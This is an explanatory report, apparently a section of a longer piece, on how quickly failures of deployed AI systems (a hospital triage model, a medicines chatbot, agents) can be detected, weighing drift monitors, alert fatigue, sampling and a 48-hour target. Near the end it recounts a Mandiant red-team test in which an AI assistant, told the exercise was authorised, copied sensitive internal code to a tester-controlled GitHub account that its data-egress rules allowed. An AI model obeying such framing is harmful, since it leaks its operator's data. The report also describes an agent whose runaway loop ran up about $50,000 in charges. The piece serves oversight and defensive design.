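The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists automated graders and human reviewers among its sources of evidence. Both can react to a wrong answer within minutes, but a grader needs information that the model lacks. If the hospital had asked a second AI model to check the triage scores in March using the same false blood results, the second model would probably have approved most of the scores.

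Overrides depend on what staff can see. On 3 March, a nurse moved a seriously ill man up the queue because he looked worse than his score suggested. Suppose nurses normally override 2 per cent of the scores, or three a day, and the fault doubled that rate. By Siegmund's approximation, a CUSUM chart of overrides, set to give about one false alarm a year, would have raised an alarm after about four days instead of the 14 that the hospital took. The chart would have helped much less with the interpreter problem, because a nurse who can't easily talk to a patient is less likely to notice that the score is too low.

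### Tests of monitoring without outcomes

Researchers have tried to build monitors that react only to harmful changes and don't need outcomes, but false alarms are a central difficulty. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) at American Express say false alarms become extremely hard to control when a company checks very large datasets periodically and has to wait for the correct answers. They adapted control charts to the problem and report that their method detects changes more reliably than earlier ones when computing power is limited.

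*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) gives detection rates for a monitor called D3M. D3M creates many slightly different versions of a model's final layer and measures how strongly their predictions differ from the model's own on a batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the disagreement is greater than in 90 per cent of ordinary batches, so about one ordinary batch in ten can cause a false alarm.

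They tested D3M on three kinds of data where the model was known to perform worse:

| New data | Detected with 10 cases | With 20 cases | With 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Photographs from a newly collected set | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The results for heart patients varied widely between runs, which may explain why detection was worse with 20 cases than with 10. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisier than the other methods they tested.

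The D3M results do not include delays in days, but the detection rate allows a rough estimate. At 150 patients a day, the emergency department would fill a batch of 50 every eight hours. If each batch had a 69 per cent chance of revealing a fault, detection would take about 12 hours on average. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent per batch, the department would also have about 110 false alarms a year. To have only one a year, it would need a rate of about 0.1 per cent, and D3M would then miss more real faults.

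Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They first trained the model on data from before 2018 and applied it to later patients. Its performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, its performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the drop about as well as the best alternatives.

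This is good evidence that a monitor can ignore some harmless changes, but all the harmful changes in these tests involved cases that looked different. D3M uses only the cases and the model's predictions, so it can't detect a change that affects only the correct answers. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors tested that work without outcomes gave a reliable signal. The paper uses this result to argue for its own method, which looks for weaknesses before anyone uses the model.

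### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive many false alarms may begin to ignore real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Suppose the X-ray network runs 50 monitors like the one for the X-ray model, each checking 100 outcomes a day, and each monitored system has a real fault once every two years. The table shows the effect of different thresholds, estimated with Siegmund's approximation.

| False alarms per monitor | Average delay | False alarms from all 50 | Share of alarms that are real |
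|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 1.5 days | 7 a day | 1 in 105 |
| One a month | 2.8 days | 50 a month | 1 in 25 |
| One a year | 5.7 days | 4 a month | 1 in 3 |
| One in ten years | 8.5 days | 5 a year | 5 in 6 |

A team that wants to detect faults within 48 hours might start by setting each monitor's threshold to allow one false alarm a week. It would then have to investigate seven false alarms a day across all its monitors, and after a few weeks it would probably raise the thresholds. If it settled on one false alarm a year from each monitor, the average detection delay would nearly quadruple, even though only the thresholds had changed.

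Raising the alarm threshold often prevents many false alarms while adding little delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the time between false alarms from a CUSUM grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. At 100 outcomes a day, cutting false alarms from one a year to one in ten years adds just under three days to detection. For the portable X-rays, with five checks a day, the same cut would add nearly two months. Applying the same false-alarm policy to every monitor would therefore slow detection most in the smallest groups.

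Nguyen and colleagues note that smaller batches can reveal a critical change sooner but may produce more alarms, so users have to choose a batch size that suits their tolerance for alert fatigue. They did not test how staff respond to the alarms.

The figures in the table also depend on somebody reading each alarm immediately, but nobody read the hospital's email of 9 March when it arrived. Allowing one false alarm a year instead of one a month would have added only about three days to the delay in the X-ray example, and staff might have opened the email if they had received fewer false alarms.

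## What a 48-hour target assumes about monitoring coverage

No law, technical standard or research paper appears to set a 48-hour detection target for high-risk AI systems. Sidhu and colleagues recommend targets without giving a number, and the two companies that publish numbers, PurpleSec and Serverion, chose much shorter ones. It is therefore safest to treat 48 hours as an example. The example is useful because the target sounds reasonable and a hospital board might well believe its staff could meet it, even though a monthly check can't.

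The AI Act also sets a two-day limit, but it applies to reporting some serious incidents and starts only when the provider becomes aware of them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers notify a government agency within 24 hours, also counted from discovery. The European Commission describes the AI Act's reporting duty as an early warning system for regulators, but regulators are warned only about incidents that somebody has already found.

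Exceeds AI's *12 Essential AI Governance KPIs for Engineering Leaders* sets a target of under 48 hours for giving regulators requested technical documents. Bajaj reports a median detection time of 48 hours for integration failures, which is a measurement of past incidents, not a recommended target.

### A mean of 48 hours and a limit of 48 hours

A board that adopts the figure still has to decide whether it means an average or a limit. Suppose staff are equally likely to discover a fault in every hour that it runs. Detection times then follow an exponential distribution:

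share still undetected after t hours = e^(−t ÷ mean)

With a mean detection time of 48 hours, 37 per cent of faults (e^(−1)) would still be undetected after 48 hours, and about 5 per cent would run for more than six days. To detect 95 per cent of faults within 48 hours, the hospital would need a mean of 16 hours.

Real detection times are usually more lopsided than this, so a hospital could report a mean of 48 hours even though one failure went unnoticed for weeks. A 48-hour limit on every incident would rule this out, but no hospital could show it had met the limit, because it can't prove that nothing remains undetected.

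A more realistic goal is to find 95 per cent of all failures within 48 hours. That total includes failures nobody finds, so the hospital has to estimate how many its monitors miss.

### Six conditions for finding a failure in time

Staff can find a failure within 48 hours only if all of these are true:

1. The AI system is in the organisation's inventory.
2. The failure leaves a trace.
3. A log records the trace.
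4. Somebody is allowed to read the log.
5. A monitor or reviewer checks for that kind of failure.
6. A person acts on the alert in time, even at a weekend.

If each condition holds for 95 per cent of the failures that met the earlier ones, all six hold for 74 per cent of failures (0.95⁶). At 90 per cent each, all six hold for 53 per cent. To find 95 per cent of failures in time, the hospital would need each condition to hold for more than 99 per cent of the failures that met the earlier ones.

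*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations struggle with these conditions. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops that had more than 250 participants in spring 2025. It lists problems but does not estimate how common each one is.

Even the inventory of AI systems is hard to get right. Workshop participants said that employees with approved AI tools may still use personal accounts for some questions. If a doctor at the hospital pastes notes into a chatbot on a private phone, the hospital has no way to monitor the answer. Participants also asked when an AI feature inside an ordinary commercial product needs its own monitoring. Whitenack claims in *How to measure AI governance compliance* that a regulated company that thinks it has one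 AI system usually has between five and fifty, counting every model and connected tool. He gives no data for this range, and he was writing for a company that sells software to manage such inventories.

Ordinary security tools can't detect some AI failures. Microsoft lists other signs of an incident, such as odd patterns in the output, a jump in user complaints or a model that behaves differently after an update, but says many organisations have not yet set up their AI systems to capture them. The clearest sign is often a wrong answer, but recognising it requires knowing the right one, and research that Rao and colleagues cite describes correct labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

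Logs may be incomplete because several computers, often run by different companies, handle a single request. In the triage case, the laboratory's system held the real blood results and the supplier's server held the normal values that the model used instead, so each log looked fine by itself. Privacy rules can stop anyone from combining them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

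Staff who can read the logs still have to choose what to look for. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, and some mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. The hospital's tool tracked the share of urgent scores, which is easy to count, but no one had set up a check on the blood results.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the hospital's safety team works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, and alerts arrive evenly through the week. An alert that arrives at 5 p.m. on Friday goes unread for 64 hours. Alerts that arrive between then and 9 a.m. on Saturday go unread for more than 48 hours, so about one alert in ten would miss a 48-hour limit even if the monitor reacted instantly. The average wait is only about 15 hours, so the same team could easily meet a mean of 48 hours.

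### The share of failures found in time

These conditions hold more often for some kinds of failure than for others. An organisation can estimate its overall result by adding up the kinds:

share found in time = sum of (share of failures × coverage × chance of timely detection)

Coverage is the share of failures of one kind that some monitor or reviewer can observe. The chance of timely detection is the chance that staff find a covered failure within 48 hours. Suppose the hospital's AI systems have four kinds of failure:

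| Kind of failure | Share of failures | Coverage | Chance of timely detection | Found in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes and errors | 40% | 95% | 98% | 37.2% |
| Sudden wrong outputs, for example after a bad release | 30% | 60% | 70% | 12.6% |
| Gradual drift | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Unfair results for a small group | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| All | 100% | 68% | 75% | 51% |

The hospital finds about half of its failures within 48 hours. But if it never learns of the failures its monitoring doesn't cover, its records will show that it found three out of four in time.

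Faster monitors alone could not raise the result above 68 per cent. A perfectly timely crash monitor would add less than one percentage point, because the existing one is already good. Extending coverage of sudden wrong outputs from 60 to 90 per cent would add more than six points, even if detection were no faster.

The calculation also counts a brief crash and a month of unfair scores as one failure each. Suppose crashes cause 10 per cent of the harm, sudden wrong outputs 40 per cent, drift 30 per cent and unfair results 20 per cent. If each type is weighted by its share of the harm instead of its share of failures, the result falls from 51 to 28 per cent.

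The hospital could estimate coverage and timeliness by planting faults, but that would not show how often each kind of failure happens. Its own records are a poor guide because they mostly contain the kinds of failure it is good at finding. If drift made up 30 per cent of failures, unfair results 20 per cent, and the other two kinds 25 per cent each, the hospital would find only 35 per cent of failures in time.

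Public records have the same gap. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can measure risk from incident databases without knowing how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents they report. A hospital could therefore use such a database to list possible failures, but not to estimate how often each one occurs.

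### Looking for rare failures in a sample

Many organisations check AI outputs by having people read a random sample. This works badly for rare failures. Suppose a national health service runs a chatbot that gives 50,000 answers a day about medicines, and a fault makes one answer in 10,000 harmful. That is about five harmful answers a day. Staff read 1 per cent of all answers and recognise 80 per cent of the harmful ones they see:

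harmful answers found per day = 5 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.04

The average wait for the first find is 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 days, by which time the chatbot has given about 125 harmful answers. The chance of a find within two days is

1 − e^(−2 × 0.04) = about 8 per cent

To raise this to 95 per cent, staff would have to read about 37 per cent of all answers. The table gives how many full-time reviewers would need to be on duty each day if each answer takes one minute to read.

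| Result | Share of answers read | Answers read per day | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% chance of detection within 48 hours | 1% | 500 | 1 |
| Mean detection time of 48 hours | 12.5% | 6,250 | 13 |
| 95% chance of detection within 48 hours | 37% | 18,700 | 39 |

Treating 48 hours as a limit that is almost certain to be met, rather than as a mean, triples the number of reviewers needed. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that staff read each answer as soon as the chatbot gives it and that one harmful answer is enough to convince them that something is wrong with the system. A reviewer who reads 480 answers a day would see a harmful one about once every 21 working days, and may by then be reading less carefully.

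The result also depends on what counts as an incident. If each harmful answer is a separate incident, staff who review the 1 per cent sample find 0.8 per cent of incidents and never find the rest. Because staff find those few on the day they occur, the health service could report an MTTD of less than a day.

A filter that flags suspicious answers makes better use of reviewers. Suppose it flags 2 per cent of answers, including 70 per cent of the harmful ones. Two or three reviewers reading everything it flags would find 2.8 harmful answers a day, and the average wait would drop from 25 days to about nine hours. But a new fault may produce harmful answers that the filter never flags. Only the random sample could then find them, with the same 8 per cent chance as before.

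AI providers combine several layers of monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen inputs and outputs as they happen, slower classifiers that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and other monitors that periodically search the stored logs for failures the fast filters can't detect. A 48-hour target leaves time for the slower classifiers, but log reviews can meet it only if they run at least every two days.

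Small systems may produce too few outputs in 48 hours to reveal a rare fault. The triage model scores 300 patients in that time. If a fault affected one score in 10,000, the chance of any wrong score among those 300 would be only 3 per cent, so even checking every score would probably not reveal the fault within 48 hours of the release. The hospital could reliably meet the target only if the 48 hours were counted from the first wrong score.

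### Who can see a failure

No single organisation has a view of every sign that an AI system is causing harm, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. For the triage model, the split would look roughly like this:

| | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Releases, model versions, errors, scores from all its hospitals | What happened to the patients |
| Hospital | Patient records, staff overrides, outcomes | Unannounced updates, the same fault at other hospitals |
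| Patients | How long they waited and whether they got worse | Their scores and how long similar patients waited |

Rao and colleagues found similar gaps across the industry. Developers often don't know how people use their models unless the companies deploying those models collect and share that information. Workshop participants also complained that they couldn't see what outside suppliers did with their data.

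Sharing data can make detection much faster. One hospital would need about three weeks to see the 250 or so patients who could reveal the interpreter problem. If 20 similar hospitals had the same fault and pooled their data, they would see 250 patients in about a day. The supplier is the obvious one to pool the data, but it would need to know which patients used an interpreter, and the hospitals may not be free to share that.

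Combined coverage also depends on how many of the same failures the supplier and the hospital detect. Suppose each finds half of all failures within 48 hours. If a failure that one misses is no harder than usual for the other to find, they find 75 per cent between them. If both are good at noticing crashes and bad at everything else, they may still find only 50 per cent.

Patients and other users can fill some of the gaps, but only if reporting is easy. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may not report a problem if the process is too burdensome or they don't know they can. Participants added that most people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Responses from unhappy users can still help detect harm, but a patient who speaks little of the local language may be both badly served by the triage model and unable to fill in the complaint form.

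Rao and colleagues leave open who should monitor and how often, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A 48-hour target therefore has to specify which organisation it applies to. If the hospital recognises a fault after 30 hours and then takes the full 24 hours that the Commission's draft guidance allows for telling the supplier, the supplier learns of the fault after 54 hours. The hospital has met a 48-hour target, but the supplier has missed it.

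### One number for three systems

Even with full coverage, the harm from 48 hours of undetected failure can vary widely. The triage model would score 300 patients in that time, and some of them could die.

If a hiring tool that screens 500 applications a day begins to reject good candidates, it will screen 1,000 applications in the next 48 hours. If the employer sends all its rejections at the end of a two-week application period, it could find the fault on day 13, screen everyone again and harm nobody. But some good candidates may accept other jobs within the 48 hours if the tool sends rejections every evening.

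AI agents can do damage in much less than 48 hours. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from a Mandiant report in which a company's accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive requests to other software in under an hour. The agent ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. At that rate, the charges would reach about $2.4 million in 48 hours, though most companies would probably notice the bill or reach a spending limit first.

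The table shows how quickly somebody would have to detect each fault to keep the harm within an assumed limit.

| System | Exposure in 48 hours | Assumed limit | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage model | 300 patients | 50 patients | 8 hours |
| Hiring tool with rejections every two weeks | 1,000 applications | No wrong rejection sent | Up to 14 days |
| Accounting agent | $2.4 million | $5,000 | 6 minutes |

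The longest time is more than 3,000 times the shortest. An accounting agent is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act, but an agent that books operations or approves benefits could act just as fast.

Someone also has to be able to stop the system. AI-Radar's *The “Blind Spot” in AI Incident Management* reports on a survey by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems. In the survey, 59 per cent of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident, and only 21 per cent said they could intervene meaningfully within half an hour. At the accounting agent's rate, a half-hour delay costs $25,000 even if someone notices the loop at once.

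The best argument for a single number is that everyone can understand it. It would also let a regulator compare hospitals and prevent suppliers from setting themselves generous targets. A 48-hour target may be defensible as an outer limit for sudden, visible failures, but it is too loose for fast agents and impossible to meet for faults that take weeks of data to show up. The hiring tool could also have such a fault if it began to reject slightly more applicants from one small group.

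Grading the target by incident severity doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how severe an incident is before it is detected. PurpleSec lists typical response times from under 15 minutes for the most severe incidents to under 24 hours for the least, which makes sense because a team responding to an incident has already seen it. A detection target has to depend on what the hospital knows in advance, such as what the system does, how many people it affects each day and which failures are likely.

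### Alternatives to a single target

#### Targets for each kind of failure

The hospital could set a target of one hour for crashes, 48 hours for sudden wrong outputs and three months for drift, measured from the breach of a published tolerance. Unfair results for a small group might need an audit twice a year instead of a target in hours. Each target would be based on how soon evidence can appear, so a missed target would more often point to poor monitoring than to bad luck.

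The weakness is that someone has to classify each failure after finding it. If the hospital found a bad release after ten days, it might be tempted to call the problem drift. A failure that fits none of the kinds would have no target, although unfamiliar failures often stay hidden longest.

#### Limits on exposure

An organisation could set its target as an acceptable number of patients exposed to a fault, such as 50, instead of converting that number into hours. A busy system would then have less time to detect a fault than a quiet one. However, this would not protect everyone equally. At a small hospital with ten emergency patients a day, a limit of 50 allows a fault to run for five days, and every patient who arrives in that time is exposed to it.

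Exposure limits also give credit for precautions that MTTD penalises. IBM notes that failures in deployed AI systems appear within minutes or hours and require automated protection, such as rollbacks and canaries. A canary is a release that goes to a small share of users first. Suppose a fault in the triage model becomes visible after it has affected 60 patients, and staff then take two days to read the alert:

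| | Release to all patients | Release to 10% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored by the new version per day | 150 | 15 |
| Time until the fault is visible | 0.4 days | 4 days |
| Time until staff read the alert | 2 days | 2 days |
| Time to detect | 2.4 days | 6 days |
| Patients affected by then | 360 | 90 |

With the cautious release, a problem affects a quarter as many patients but takes two and a half times as long to detect. A manager judged only on a 48-hour target would have a reason to release the new version to everyone at once.

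An exposure limit can also include people affected after detection. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, which *The Law of Stop* (2026) reproduces, a regulator that finds that a system presents a risk must give its operator at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the hospital kept using the triage model for those three weeks, the model would score another 3,150 patients. The hospital's separate duty to suspend a risky system should prevent this, but if it didn't, a detection target would not count those patients.

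The hospital still needs a start date to count the people affected, and someone has to decide how many affected people are acceptable. When the harm is financial, an organisation can avoid both problems with a hard cap. If the accounting agent had needed a person's approval after every $1,000, the loop would have stopped in just over a minute, even if no one was monitoring it.

#### Coverage targets

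A coverage target measures what an organisation monitors before anything goes wrong, so it needs no incidents and no start dates. Whitenack proposes one version:

control coverage = AI systems with enforced controls ÷ all AI systems

Coverage is one of five core measures in his scheme, none of which is a detection time. The figure is accurate only if the inventory is complete. If the hospital lists ten systems and has controls on nine, it reports 90 per cent. If it actually has 30 systems, the true figure is 30 per cent, and finding the missing 20 would lower its reported coverage.

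Counting monitored systems is also little help in judging which kinds of failure would be detected. A triage model with a crash monitor counts as covered, even though that monitor can't detect a wrong score. A better measure would list each system's likely failures and count those that some monitor can detect. The hospital should then plant faults to check that the monitors detect them, since a monitor can stay on the list for months without working.

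High coverage doesn't guarantee fast detection. A yearly audit might cover every kind of failure and still detect failures six months late on average. A coverage target would therefore work best with a rule on how often each check must run. A regulator could verify both during an ordinary inspection, without waiting for an incident.

#### Blocking actions before they take effect

For some failures, an organisation can avoid the need for fast detection by holding the action until a person approves it. If the hospital had required its booking agent to ask a person before cancelling more than five appointments at once, the mass cancellation at 2.10 a.m. would have waited for the morning staff, and no patient would have lost an appointment.

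The hospital can't hold the triage model's scores for approval, because the patients are already waiting. But it could block a score when the inputs look wrong. If the model had sent patients with missing blood results to a nurse instead of scoring them, the fault of 2 March would have caused extra work from the first hour and probably little harm.

Approval takes time, and staff may stop reading what they approve. ISACA warns that human oversight alone may not be enough to catch problems before they escalate. Rao and colleagues cite a similar concern that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live AI systems. If the booking agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a rule holds 1 per cent of them for approval, staff have 20 to review. If the rule holds 20 per cent, they have 400 and would probably approve many after barely reading them.

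Blocking also works only on actions that its designers knew to be dangerous. In a Mandiant security test described by Help Net Security, testers told an AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised exercise and gave it access to an account they controlled on GitHub, a site for storing code. The assistant copied sensitive internal code to that account. The company's restrictions on where the assistant could send data allowed this because the company had approved GitHub as a destination. An organisation that relies on blocking still has to detect the harmful actions that its rules allow.
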